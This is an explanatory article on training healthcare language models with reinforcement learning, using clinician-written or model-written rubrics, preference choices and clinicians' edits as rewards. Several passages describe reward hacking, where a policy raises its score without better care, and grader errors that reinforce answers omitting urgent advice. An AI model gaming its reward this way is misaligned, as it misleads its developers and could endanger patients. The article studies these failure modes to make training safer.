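# Clinician review and clinical rubrics as the reward for training healthcare AI models

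## How a reward trains a model, and where clinicians can shape it

Reinforcement learning trains a language model using scores. The model writes several answers to one question, a scorer gives each answer a number, and the training program adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics, a program can score an answer by comparing it with the known result. In healthcare, the answer is often a reply to a worried patient or a note for a colleague, and no program can reliably identify a good one. The score then has to come from clinicians, from written criteria that another model applies, or from what later happened to the patient.

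### After the first training

A language model first learns to predict text. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it trained its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), all from web pages and e-books. A model at this stage can continue a passage fluently, but developers have not yet trained it for any particular job. The next step is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect questions with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. Reinforcement learning commonly comes after that.

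Fine-tuning requires people to write out a good answer, while reinforcement learning requires only a way to tell a better answer from a worse one, because the model does the writing. Reinforcement learning therefore suits medicine, where one question has many acceptable answers. Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, object to fine-tuning alone because it reduces correctness, safety, completeness and communication to imitating a single reference text.

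What a model learns depends on how its answers are judged. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) distinguishes training against a learned judge, a second model that has learned people's preferences, from training against a program such as a unit test. A program would be preferable in healthcare, but developers mostly have to use something closer to a learned judge.

### Why a consultation has no answer key

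DeepSeek skipped fine-tuning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and built the reward from rules. The model had to put its final answer to a maths problem in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a program could compare it with the correct answer. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. The reward did not depend on whether the reasoning was sound, but accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination still rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

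DeepSeek was much more cautious with requests that have no known answer. For these, it trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers that another language model had compared, and it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage. The company found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking, in which the score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not. *DeepSeek-R1* names writing as a task for which reliable rewards are hard to build.

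Parts of medicine resemble mathematics. A multiple-choice examination has an answer key, and researchers have trained models on such keys. But even when an answer contains a number, checking for that number can be a poor way to grade a reply. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a training question about a man with severe metabolic acidosis, for whom a standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate. The reference answer works through the formula and then recommends about 150 over the first four hours, because rapid full correction carries risks. A program that looked for 780 would reward a dose the reference answer advises against, while one that looked for 150 would pass a reply that reached the figure by luck.

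A clinical note is harder still. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that interviews a patient and drafts a note in the standard four parts (what the patient reports, what the examiner finds, the assessment and the plan). The software forces the draft into that structure, so a check on structure would always pass. But one real draft in the paper fails to mention that the next steps might require moving the patient to hospital care, and it fell short on the escalation item in the physicians' evaluation criteria. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a single reward signal captures the quality of a healthcare answer badly, because that quality has many dimensions and depends on context.

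### Criteria, points and a feverish baby

The usual workaround is to break quality into pieces small enough to check. A criterion is one checkable statement about an answer, such as "tells the parent to seek urgent care". A rubric is a list of criteria with points, written for one case or for a class of cases. The grader, also called a judge or a verifier, is a language model that reads an answer and decides whether it meets each criterion. A formula converts these verdicts into the reward, the number that an answer receives during training. The policy is the language model being trained. The term comes from older reinforcement learning, where it meant a rule for choosing the next action. For a language model, the next action is the next token.

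In their simplest version, Gunjal and colleagues compute the reward as the points for the criteria met divided by the total points available. They note that checking a mathematics answer is the same calculation with a single criterion. The same training method can therefore be used in medicine, but there are now several criteria, which somebody has to choose and a fallible model has to apply.

Suppose a parent writes "My baby has a fever". The rubric below is invented to show how scoring works and is not medical guidance.

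- A: when a young infant needs urgent assessment (10 points)
- B: dosing of fever medicine by weight (4 points)
- C: fluids (3 points)
- D: warning signs (5 points)
- E: how to take a temperature (2 points)

The policy writes four answers. One covers only the urgent assessment. Another covers everything except that. A third gives dosing and thermometer advice and stops there, and the last leaves out only those two items. Additive scoring, which adds up the points, ranks them like this:

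| Criteria met | Points | Reward | Reward minus group mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10/24 | 0.42 | −0.08 | −0.45 |
| B, C, D, E | 14/24 | 0.58 | +0.08 | +0.45 |
| B, E | 6/24 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −1.34 |
| A, C, D | 18/24 | 0.75 | +0.25 | +1.34 |

### One step of GRPO

The last two columns belong to the training method. A reward of 0.58 means little by itself, since on an easy question it might be poor and on a hard one excellent. Older methods train a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict what score to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which does without that network and takes the other answers to the same question as the yardstick. For each answer *i* in the group,

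advantage *i* = (reward *i* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here the mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.186. The answer with A, C and D scores 0.25 above the mean, which is 1.34 standard deviations (0.25 divided by 0.186).

The training program then assigns the answer's advantage to every token in it. A positive advantage raises the probability of those tokens, and a negative one lowers it. A cap limits how much the policy can gain from changing a lot on one batch of answers, and a penalty keeps it close to a reference copy of itself. Because every token gets the same advantage, if the answer with A, C and D also contained a false statement that no criterion mentioned, training would make that statement more probable too.

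Of the two answers in the middle of the range, the one that never mentions urgent assessment scored 14 and the one that gives only urgent assessment scored 10. Training works as designed when it makes the first more likely and the second less likely. A veto, a rule that removes credit when a required criterion fails, would reverse that order. The result also depends on the other answers in the group. If the other three had all scored 18, the reply with 14 would have been the worst in its group, and training would have made it less likely.

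Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which the answers score nearly alike, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified as a bias. Suppose four later answers all meet A to D and two of them also explain the thermometer. Their scores are 24, 24, 22 and 22, and their advantages are +1 and −1. The two points for temperature-taking now push the model more than twice as hard as omitting urgent assessment did above. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a technical overview, describes a variant that corrects this by subtracting the mean without dividing. The thermometer would then count for 0.04 in either direction and the two middle answers in the table for 0.08.

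When all the answers tie, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question, as Ahmadi and colleagues point out. Answers can tie despite large clinical differences. An answer with only A scores 10, as does one with C, D and E. *ConRub-Med* (2026) handles exact ties by adding pairwise comparisons, and in its experiments this helped most with generalization.

### Training reward, test and sign-off

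"Clinicians reviewed the model" can mean three different things. Clinicians may have given judgements that feed the reward, which changes the policy. They may have tested a finished policy without changing it. Or they may have signed off on individual outputs, reading each one and deciding whether it could go to the patient.

The heart study by Ahmadi and colleagues contains the first two. During training, a large open model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded six answers to each question against the rubric, one criterion at a time. The researchers then tested the trained model on 500 heart-related questions from HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians. Accuracy rose from 0.362 before training to 0.502 after. GPT-OSS-120B also graded the answers in this test, so part of the gain could come from answers that suit this grader.

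A practising clinician also rated 56 of the trained model's answers, but these ratings were not used in the reward. The clinician found 34 of the answers acceptable and rated only one unsafe, but judged that eight could cause serious or life-threatening harm if someone acted on them without further clinical input. These ratings are useful to know before anyone uses the model, but they don't show whether the training helped, because the review included no ratings of the untrained model's answers. The paper calls the reviewer independent, but the reviewer is one of its authors.

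Vedadi and colleagues studied a system that needs a physician's sign-off before it gives a patient advice. The system takes the patient's history but withholds any individual diagnosis or treatment advice. It sends a draft note and a draft patient message to a primary care physician, who can edit both and then either authorises the message or arranges a follow-up consultation. The physician remains accountable for the decision. The researchers tested the system in 60 simulated scenarios with actors as patients, and they note that the set-up does not replicate existing clinical practice.

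None of the three can replace another. A good average on 500 questions does not show whether today's message to this parent is safe. A physician who corrects that message protects one family, but the policy will keep producing the same draft unless someone turns the correction into training data.

### Where clinicians can enter training

Clinicians can first shape the reward when the rubric is written. A clinician can decide that urgent assessment belongs in it, word the criterion so that a grader can apply it, and make it worth 10 points when the thermometer criterion is worth 2. These are all clinical decisions, including the points. The work can be extensive. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of Chinese medical models, physicians curated 30 criteria for each of 2,500 cases. In much published work, clinicians do less than this. Gunjal and colleagues had language models draft most of their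 training rubrics from reference answers, and Yang and colleagues look for criteria that can serve many questions, because writing a new rubric for every question is expensive. A written rubric appeals to clinical organisations because people can read it, so a paediatrician can look at the fever rubric and object to a line. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) contrast rubrics with the single opaque number that older preference training relies on.

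Clinicians can also rate the answers, by marking them or by choosing the better of two. These ratings catch things that the rubric's author missed. A clinician who compared the two middle answers might well prefer the one that gives only urgent assessment, and that disagreement with the points would be a sign that the points need work. But clinicians cannot rate every answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 512 answers at each of 10,400 steps, over five million in all. Even the small heart study, with six answers a round for 1,000 rounds and at least four criteria per question, needed at least 24,000 verdicts in about 26 hours. Clinicians' ratings therefore usually have to train or correct an automatic scorer.

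This makes the grader a third place where clinicians can intervene. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "vacuous credit", an error in which graders give high marks on a criterion although the answer lacks the required information. If the grader in the fever example wrongly credits A to the answer that meets only B to E, that answer's score rises from 14 points to 24, and its advantage from +0.45 to +1.36. The advantage of the answer with A, C and D, which does mention urgent assessment, drops from +1.34 to +0.50. This one wrong verdict makes the answer without the urgent advice the most strongly reinforced of the four. Clinicians can find this kind of error by checking a sample of verdicts against the answers. The average reward alone doesn't reveal it, because the wrongly given credit raises the average.

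The last step is deciding whether anyone may use the trained version. Training runs produce many versions, and the one with the highest reward is not necessarily the safest. Two medical experts rated the criteria in *ConRub-Med* favourably, and its policy did well on research benchmarks. But *ConRub-Med* states that neither result establishes safety for diagnosis, treatment or use by patients, and that clinical use would need independent validation in the intended setting. Clinicians who decide on release can insist on that validation, and can send a version back for retraining with different criteria.

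## Written clinical criteria and who writes them

The fever rubric above gave its criteria in shorthand. "Fluids, 3 points" doesn't specify whether the answer should tell the parent how often to offer feeds, list the signs of dehydration, or just contain the word "fluids". The policy learns to produce whatever the grader accepts, so the wording of a criterion matters as much as the decision to include it. Training also needs thousands of criteria, more than most clinical teams have time to write.

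### What a good criterion looks like

A good criterion is specific enough that two readers would look for the same thing. A grader can check it from the question and the answer, without medical knowledge it may lack. It also matters clinically, because an answer that misses it could leave the patient worse off. Gunjal and colleagues require every criterion to be self-contained, so that a non-expert can apply it without looking anything up, which is close to the first two properties. One of their example criteria is "Identifies non-contrast helical CT scan as the most sensitive modality for ureteric stones".

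One criterion that Yang and colleagues wrote for use across many questions is "Response recommends the appropriate tests and imaging for the patient condition." The word "appropriate" leaves the clinical decision to the grader, though most clinicians would accept it because they often talk about an "appropriate work-up." If the grader and the policy make the same mistake about which scan to order, the policy is rewarded for ordering the wrong one. Naming the scan fixes this but makes the criterion narrower. In pregnancy, for example, doctors usually start with ultrasound to avoid radiation, so a criterion that required CT would mark down the better answer. It would need a stated exception or a place in a rubric written for one patient.

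"Shows empathy" is harder to fix. A grader can mark it as met after finding one sympathetic phrase, so the policy will soon open every answer with one. Clinicians who ask for empathy often want something more specific. If the parent wrote that they are terrified the fever will damage the baby's brain, a grader can check whether the answer "responds to the fear of brain damage". This matters because a frightened parent may not take in the rest of the answer. The criterion still leaves out much of what clinicians mean by empathy, such as tone, which they may capture better by comparing whole answers than by writing criteria.

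Criteria that describe mistakes need careful wording. In *InfiMed-ORBIT*, Wang, Linus and colleagues (2025) have a language model write criteria after showing it bad examples, including "Doctor was helpful" and "Fails to ask about symptoms". They forbid "Fails to" and "Does not" in any criterion that deducts points, and ask instead for a visible error, such as false reassurance about a potentially serious symptom. Instructions from Gunjal and colleagues show the risk of negative wording. They told their model to begin many pitfall criteria with "Does not mention". Elsewhere they explain that they word pitfalls positively, so that meeting one earns credit. Taken literally, the two rules together would reward the model being trained for leaving something out.

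Fourteen clinicians from seven Chinese hospitals followed stricter rules when writing criteria for *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026). They matched the wording of each criterion to the strength of the evidence, distinguishing "suggestive of" from "diagnostic of", and never scored the same medical claim twice within a case. The rubric for the bicarbonate question in the previous section breaks the second rule by giving five points for applying the formula and three more for showing largely the same calculation step by step. The safe dose earns five points.

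### Criteria for one case, for many cases and for one hospital

A case-specific rubric can name the drug, the dose and the worrying symptom, but it can't be reused for the next patient. A reusable rubric has to be general enough to cover a class of cases. Most large collections mix the two. In *ClinConsensus*, about 42% of the criteria were written for a single case, and about 60% appear in 20 or fewer cases. The physicians used proportionally more common criteria for simple cases and more specific ones for complex cases.

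Reusable criteria work best when the grader can find everything it needs in the conversation. Yang and colleagues give an example in which the untrained model was asked to turn a few facts about a child's ear infection into a standard clinical note. It added examination findings that nobody had reported, including a bulging eardrum. A grader can catch this with a general rule against inventing clinical information, without knowing about ear infections. The same list of criteria contains "The answer should provide a combination therapy", which was presumably right for the cases it came from but is wrong for any patient who needs only one drug.

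One hospital's formulary (the list of medicines it has approved) or referral pathway may contradict another's without either being wrong. *ClinConsensus* uses physician-written criteria that take account of local practice and include compliance with local regulations. Criteria based on one hospital's rules are fine for a policy that only that hospital will use, until the formulary changes. A safer design for wider use would put the current formulary into the prompt and make the criterion "recommends a drug from the list provided". The policy would then learn to follow whichever list it receives and would not need retraining when the list changed.

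### HealthBench and HealthBench Professional

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the main source of physician-written criteria in this field. It has 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 criteria, nearly ten per conversation. According to Yang and colleagues, its developers report that 262 physicians contributed over 11 months. The conversations cover seven themes, such as emergency referrals and responding under uncertainty. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. HealthBench-Hard, a subset of 1,000 especially difficult conversations, has become the usual test for newly trained models.

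Most HealthBench criteria are specific to a single conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded Google's AI-written search summaries against these criteria. Across 3,474 summaries, 35,028 of the 41,180 criteria that applied were specific to one conversation, or about ten per summary. The other 6,152, fewer than two per summary, were consensus criteria, which HealthBench shares across conversations. About 30% of the 41,180 criteria described content to avoid.

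Wang and colleagues reproduce a specific criterion from HealthBench. A parent has an adult cough syrup containing dextromethorphan, with no directions for children, and asks how to work out a safe dose for a 10-year-old. The criterion requires doses by age and gives 10 to 20 mg for ages 6 to 12 as an example. An untrained model instead calculated the dose from body weight, and its example gave a 20 kg child 60 mg, three times the top of that range. The grader marked the criterion as not met because the answer contained no dose by age. An answer that gave no dose and sent the parent to a pharmacist could have been marked the same way. Although the criterion is specific, checkable and consequential, HealthBench would need a second one to distinguish a missing dose from a dangerous one.

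There are only 34 consensus criteria, and physicians could test them because they describe conduct that recurs, such as sending an emergency to urgent care or asking for missing context. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses 60,896 grades in which 186 physicians judged model answers against these criteria, usually two physicians to each judgement. The physicians disagreed 22.5% of the time overall, and 30.0% of the time on seeking context. The dataset has no such grades for the case-specific criteria, which make up most of HealthBench, so it cannot show how often two physicians would agree about the cough syrup.

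*InclusionMed* (2026), which uses HealthBench Professional as one of its tests, describes it as 525 cases in which a clinician asks a professional question and the model has to write the next reply, sometimes after several turns. Physicians developed a separate rubric for each case, and the scoring also adjusts for the length of the answer. Having clinicians ask the questions changes which criteria are useful. Advice to see a doctor may be the most important part of a reply to a parent, but a paediatrician asking about the same baby needs to know which tests to order. *Does the Citation Matter?* removed every criterion about seeking or referring to care, which left 247 summaries with no accuracy or completeness criteria.

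### What stands in for the physician

The cheaper methods all have a language model do most of the writing or sorting. They differ mainly in what they give the model in place of a physician's judgement.

Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write rubrics for 20,166 medical questions, about half of them on diagnosis, using a reference answer for each. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria. The team then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, comparing 16 answers per question with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. On HealthBench, the best version scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a model trained on the grader's rating from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In that version, the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single rating, so the result is evidence for showing the grader a rubric but weaker evidence for adding up points by criterion. A fixed list of four generic criteria did worse than rubrics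 written for each question.

A second experiment shows how much the reference answer contributes. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| What the grader used during training | Score on the 1,000 test conversations |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the question and answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference | 32.0% |
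| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, from a reference | 35.9% |

Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric as significantly better than a rating against the reference answer, but the gap is 0.3 points. The model-written rubrics also beat the physicians' by too little to mean much. What looks like the same set-up scores 37.2% in another of their comparisons, so results may ordinarily vary between runs by as much as the gap. Physicians probably still contributed to the model-written rubrics. HealthBench supplies an ideal answer vetted by clinicians for 4,203 of its conversations, and if these were the references, the model was turning those answers into lists of criteria.

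Wang and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, write new criteria using physicians' criteria as examples. For each new consultation, their system, ORBIT, searches HealthBench for the most similar cases and criteria. It gives these to DeepSeek-R1 with instructions to write 5 to 25 new criteria without copying, each worth from −10 to +10 points. The first training set had 2,082 consultations and 25,020 criteria. Training on it raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench-Hard from 7.0 to 27.5, and with about 28,000 consultations the score reached 37.3.

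The choice of model to write the criteria had a large effect. In a smaller comparison, criteria from DeepSeek-R1 raised the policy's score from 8.1 to 20.2, while criteria from GPT-5-Chat raised it only to 12.3, although both models had expert-written HealthBench examples to work from. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to restrictions on medical content in OpenAI's service.

They also tried deleting criteria that the policy already met most of the time. This saved computation and lowered the score only slightly when the cut was mild. It would be an odd way for a clinical organisation to save computation, because "Sends the parent to urgent care" might be among the first criteria deleted, and the reward would then not fall if the policy stopped doing it.

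*ConRub-Med* uses criteria that several models agree on instead of criteria written by physicians. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each propose 20 to 30 criteria for a question. A fourth model removes errors and groups proposals that make the same point, and only groups with proposals from all three generators are kept. This left 49,046 criteria for 5,166 questions, plus two fixed ones per question on factual correctness and appropriateness. The grader gives +1 for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content, a distinction that the cough syrup criterion did not allow.

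Two medical experts compared the surviving criteria with criteria from a single model, without knowing which were which. They judged 136 of each, across 17 questions. Both rated 99.3% of the surviving criteria as clinically relevant, against 86.8% and 86.0% of the others. Ratings for medical validity were close to perfect for both sets. The surviving criteria were slightly more likely to bundle two requirements together, though that difference could be chance. The study had no physician-written criteria for comparison, and the experts judged only the criteria they were shown, so it did not measure what the rubrics left out. That gap matters because requiring unanimity can discard a useful criterion that only one model thought of, as *ConRub-Med* acknowledges. The three models can also agree on the same mistake.

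Requiring unanimity did improve training. Policies trained on one model's criteria scored between 23.6 and 26.0 on HealthBench-Hard, while the policy trained on the criteria that passed the unanimity requirement scored 32.7. Using the three verdicts raised the score to 36.4. Each figure comes from a single training run.

Yang and colleagues tried to apply the physicians' judgement more widely by turning specific criteria into general ones. Their method, Health-SCORE, starts from the HealthBench criteria for health data tasks, such as writing notes and interpreting results. Software grouped criteria with similar meanings, experts cleaned up the groups, and the team wrote one general criterion for each of the 29 groups that remained. Two experts then checked a sample of 500 criteria and found that 95% were in the right group. The test was lenient, because a criterion counted as a match if it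 related to one important part of its group's general criterion.

For each new question, a language model rates the relevance of each of the 29 criteria and keeps the most relevant, about 11.5 on average. When Yang and colleagues instead applied all 29 to every question, the smaller of their two trained models scored 0.051 on held-out health conversations, compared with 0.345 with selection. The comparable score with criteria that GPT-4.1 wrote for each question was 0.321. They report that training on the selected criteria was competitive with training on the physicians' case-specific ones. But the selector checks only whether a criterion is on topic, so it may rate "combination therapy" as relevant to a question about treatment even when the patient doesn't need two drugs.

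### The case for each kind of author

The main argument for model-written criteria is scale. It took 262 physicians 11 months to write criteria for 5,000 conversations, while GPT-4o wrote them for four times as many questions. In the one direct comparison, by Gunjal and colleagues, physicians' criteria worked no better as a reward than generated ones, even though they came from the same collection as the test criteria, which should have given them an advantage. Physicians also disagree often enough that a single physician's rubric can't be treated as a gold standard.

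The argument for physicians is strongest where a criterion has to anticipate harm. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the generated pitfall criteria left the score unchanged at 37.2%, and they suggest that predicting a model's most serious mistakes often takes human intuition and expertise. *ConRub-Med* cites another benchmark, RubricBench, as finding a substantial gap between experts' rubrics and generated ones. Physicians can also be held accountable for the criteria they write. No one declares their interests when GPT-4o writes the criteria and GPT-4o-mini applies them, but in the evidence-traceable benchmark, all physicians involved in annotation, review and adjudication declared their interests in the models under test and related products. Anyone with a direct conflict stayed out of the final decision on the affected criterion.

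The scores do not settle this, because they are averages over a thousand conversations. If physicians' criteria prevented one dangerous omission in every 200 answers, the average would hardly change, but the difference would matter a great deal to a hospital. The comparison does support letting models draft the routine criteria, such as the facts that a good answer about kidney stones should include. Physicians could then spend their time on criteria for mistakes that would hurt someone and on deleting criteria that are wrong.

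*ClinAlign* (2026) uses a similar division of labour. Three physicians first choose the better of two answers, and GPT-5.1 drafts criteria based on the majority's choice. One physician then marks errors, unclear wording and missing checks, and a second audits the changes. A rubric is finished only when both agree. The project completed 7,034 rubrics with 111 physicians, which exceeds the number of conversations in HealthBench.

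### Training in HealthBench's style and testing on HealthBench

Most of the results above come from training with HealthBench criteria, or criteria modelled on them, as the reward and then measuring the improvement with HealthBench criteria. A policy could therefore do well by learning what HealthBench's physicians tend to put in a rubric, which overlaps with good care but is not the same thing.

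Wang and colleagues took training examples from HealthBench and tested on its HealthBench-Hard subset, but they describe the training examples inconsistently. In the main text, they write that they used only the 4,000 conversations outside HealthBench-Hard. In an appendix, they describe using "the 5,000 curated rubrics from HealthBench", which would include the test. The appendix may just be loosely worded, since they also filtered for wording and meaning to keep test criteria out, but the difference matters for a headline result.

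Yang and colleagues say that they avoid circularity by testing on physicians' criteria instead of their own 29. This avoids one kind of circularity, but the 29 came from the same source as the test. Experts checked 500 criteria, or 10% of the total, which implies a total of about 5,000. The health data theme has 477 conversations with about 10.5 criteria each, which also comes to about 5,000. So the criteria for the test conversations seem to have been used to produce the 29 as well. The 29 are too general to reveal the answer to a particular question, but they do reveal what the test usually rewards.

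Keeping HealthBench out of the rubric writing removes the direct overlap. *ConRub-Med* did this, and a search for duplicates found no HealthBench-Hard questions among its training questions. Its results on six medical tests, for a model with 4 billion parameters and one with 32 billion, show a different problem:

| Test | 4B before | 4B after | 32B before | 32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | 6.3 | 39.0 | 9.5 | 33.2 |
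| MedXpertQA | 16.6 | 17.0 | 22.4 | 17.6 |
| DiagnosisArena | 40.7 | 44.2 | 48.6 | 47.2 |
| MedMCQA | 57.5 | 59.1 | 69.0 | 68.6 |
| PubMedQA | 76.4 | 71.8 | 71.6 | 74.4 |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 78.4 | 79.5 | 85.2 | 86.1 |

Scores on HealthBench-Hard rose by 33 and 24 points for the two models, and no other score changed by more than five. HealthBench-Hard accounts for almost all of the rise in the smaller model's medical average, and without it the larger model's average would have fallen.

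This pattern could reflect a useful improvement, since the other five tests mostly require a choice among fixed answers. Training on rubrics may teach a model to apply its existing medical knowledge in a full reply without teaching it new medicine. But the same pattern would appear if the model had learned to write the kind of answer that scores well on rubrics. Wang and colleagues' scores by heading are consistent with both explanations. In their largest run, completeness rose from 0.8 to 48.9 and accuracy from 24.1 to 38.1, while communication quality fell from 57.5 to 42.1.

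Better evidence comes from criteria that other people wrote for another purpose. Yang and colleagues also tested their policies on an English translation they made of CSEDB, a Chinese benchmark with its own tasks and criteria for safety and effectiveness. Of the rewards they compared, Health-SCORE gave the best results on CSEDB for both model sizes. This makes it less likely that the policies had only learned patterns specific to HealthBench, although a language model still applied the criteria.

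## Clinicians' ratings, preferences and edits as training data

A clinician who reads a finished answer can react to a mistake that no rubric mentions. To train on that reaction, developers have to turn it into a number, and how much information they lose depends on what they ask the clinician to do.

### Ratings on a scale

The simplest feedback a clinician can give is a rating, say from 1 to 5, which the training program can use directly as the reward. Ratings are absolute, so a clinician can give every answer a 1 if all of them are unsafe. But a 4 doesn't show what was missing, and clinicians use scales differently. One paediatrician might give a decent answer a 3 and another might give it a 4. If one of them rates all the answers to a question, GRPO removes the difference when it subtracts the group's mean. If they split the answers between them, the policy learns to imitate the answers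 rated by the more generous paediatrician.

Detailed instructions can narrow the gap. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) had clinicians rate health answers on ten qualities, such as safety and completeness. Raters start each quality at "strongly disagree" and move up only if the answer doesn't break the rules for the next level. The worst flaw therefore sets the rating, even if the rest of the answer is good.

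### Choosing between two answers

Asking which of two answers is better avoids the problem of strict and generous raters. To turn choices into numbers, developers train a reward model, usually with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry formula supposes that each answer has a hidden score *r* and that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

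The reward model is a language model altered to give each answer a single score. If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a clinician prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A leads by one point and 88% if A leads by two. When a clinician chose A, training raises A's score relative to B's, and does so by more if the model had scored B higher. After training on enough pairs, the model can score answers that no clinician has seen, and GRPO can use those scores as rewards.

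In the fever example, the rubric ranked the answer that never mentions urgent assessment above the one that advises only urgent assessment. If eight of ten clinicians prefer the second answer, scores fitted to their choices put it ahead by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, which reverses the rubric's order without changing the rubric itself.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. Comparisons alone therefore can't show whether the better answer is good enough to send. If neither answer tells the parent to seek urgent care, the clinician still picks one and training reinforces it. Comparisons also omit the clinician's reason for the choice. The reward model learns whatever best predicts the choices, so if the safer answers in the sample also happened to be longer, it may learn to reward length.

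### Training on choices without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses the same pairs but adjusts the policy itself. For a preferred answer *y⁺* and a rejected answer *y⁻*, it minimises

loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the policy gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability from a frozen earlier copy, and σ is the curve from the Bradley-Terry formula. The hidden score is now β times the log of π/π₀, the factor by which training has changed the answer's probability. At the start, π equals π₀, so the bracket is zero and the formula gives the clinician's choice a 50% chance. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the bracket is log 4. With β at 0.1, the chance rises only to 53%. To reach 73%, the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the other's must grow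 about 22,000-fold. Small changes to several hundred tokens are enough, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

DPO takes less compute, but it doesn't produce a separate reward model to score new answers. The preference pairs also go out of date as the model being trained changes, because they compare answers that it might no longer generate.

*Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes LLaMA-Clinic, an early model for drafting outpatient notes from conversations between doctor and patient. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained with DPO. The team first used preference pairs that ranked notes by Google's Gemini Pro above the model's own. Then three internists read three of its drafts at a time, chose the best and the worst, and corrected small errors in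 the best. The prompts came from 147 dialogues. The second of two rounds used drafts from the updated model, so the pairs reflected its current output.

Three other physicians then reviewed notes for 40 test dialogues without knowing who or what had written them. In 90.4% of the individual evaluations, they rated LLaMA-Clinic's notes acceptable or better on readiness for use, completeness and accuracy. For the assessment and plan, LLaMA-Clinic's notes scored 4.2 out of 5 for readiness, compared with 4.1 for physicians' notes. Gemini Pro had the highest average on all three measures.

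These results don't show how much the internists' choices contributed, because the blind review did not include the model from before their two rounds. The evidence that those choices helped is weaker. Two of three physician reviewers noticed fewer invented facts after the first round.

### Edits to a draft

An edit records more than a choice does, because it shows which words the clinician rejected and what they wrote instead. Developers can fine-tune on the edited version, or treat it as the preferred answer and the draft as the rejected one. Clinicians already correct AI drafts as part of their work, so producing this data takes them no extra time. However, the edits don't include the reason for each change.

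Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, show why the reason for an edit matters. They studied 30,000 visits, from more than 50 specialties, in which an AI scribe drafted the note from the conversation. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one "ungrounded" edit, meaning a change that nothing in the model's input supports. The clinician might have seen a new laboratory result or spoken to a colleague, so the addition can be correct even though the model had no access to that information. A model trained on many such additions learns to write plausible results that aren't in its input.

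Their remedy is to split each revision into atomic edits, the smallest changes that have a single purpose. They sort these by whether the change is clinical, whether the input supports it, and whether it reflects one clinician's personal style. Then they undo the unsupported and personal edits and train on what remains. Suppose a doctor adds tonight's potassium result, corrects a dose that was misrecorded in the draft, and turns the paragraphs into bullet points. Of these edits, only the corrected dose stays in the training text.

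The real notes are private, so Jeong and colleagues tested the method with simulated edits. Three small open models drafted summaries of hospital stays from 5,821 admissions in a public dataset. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the summary a clinician had written at the time. Training on the raw edits brought the models' summaries closer to the clinicians' on several measures, but it also led the models to write more unsupported content. Training on the filtered edits kept much of the improvement and largely avoided the unsupported content.

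The simulated edits probably add more than real ones would. GPT-5.5 had instructions to match all the clinical content of a summary that was usually much longer than the draft, while a doctor at the end of a shift may add one line. It is therefore uncertain how large the harm would be in practice, although the 45% figure comes from real notes. A clinical organisation can also use the ungrounded edits to find out what information the scribe lacks. If doctors keep adding laboratory results by hand, the scribe needs access to those results, which training can't provide.

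### Why clinicians can't mark every answer

Take a training run with 64 questions at each step, 8 answers to each question and 300 steps. Each step produces 512 answers, and the whole run produces

64 × 8 × 300 = 153,600 answers

Marking the run's answers at three minutes each takes 7,680 hours, or four clinicians working full time for a year. Getting three opinions on each answer would take twelve clinicians for a year. Three minutes may be optimistic. When Jeong and colleagues asked nurse practitioners to check simulated edits, 75 judgements took 22.5 hours, or 18 minutes each. At that pace, marking the run's answers once would take 46,080 hours, though the nurse practitioners had long hospital summaries to read.

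More money would not fully solve this, because the policy generates each new batch of answers only after the previous batch's rewards have updated it. Even with a hundred clinicians on call, marking would still take about 18 minutes per step, and the clinicians would have to return 300 times. The next run would need a new set of marks.

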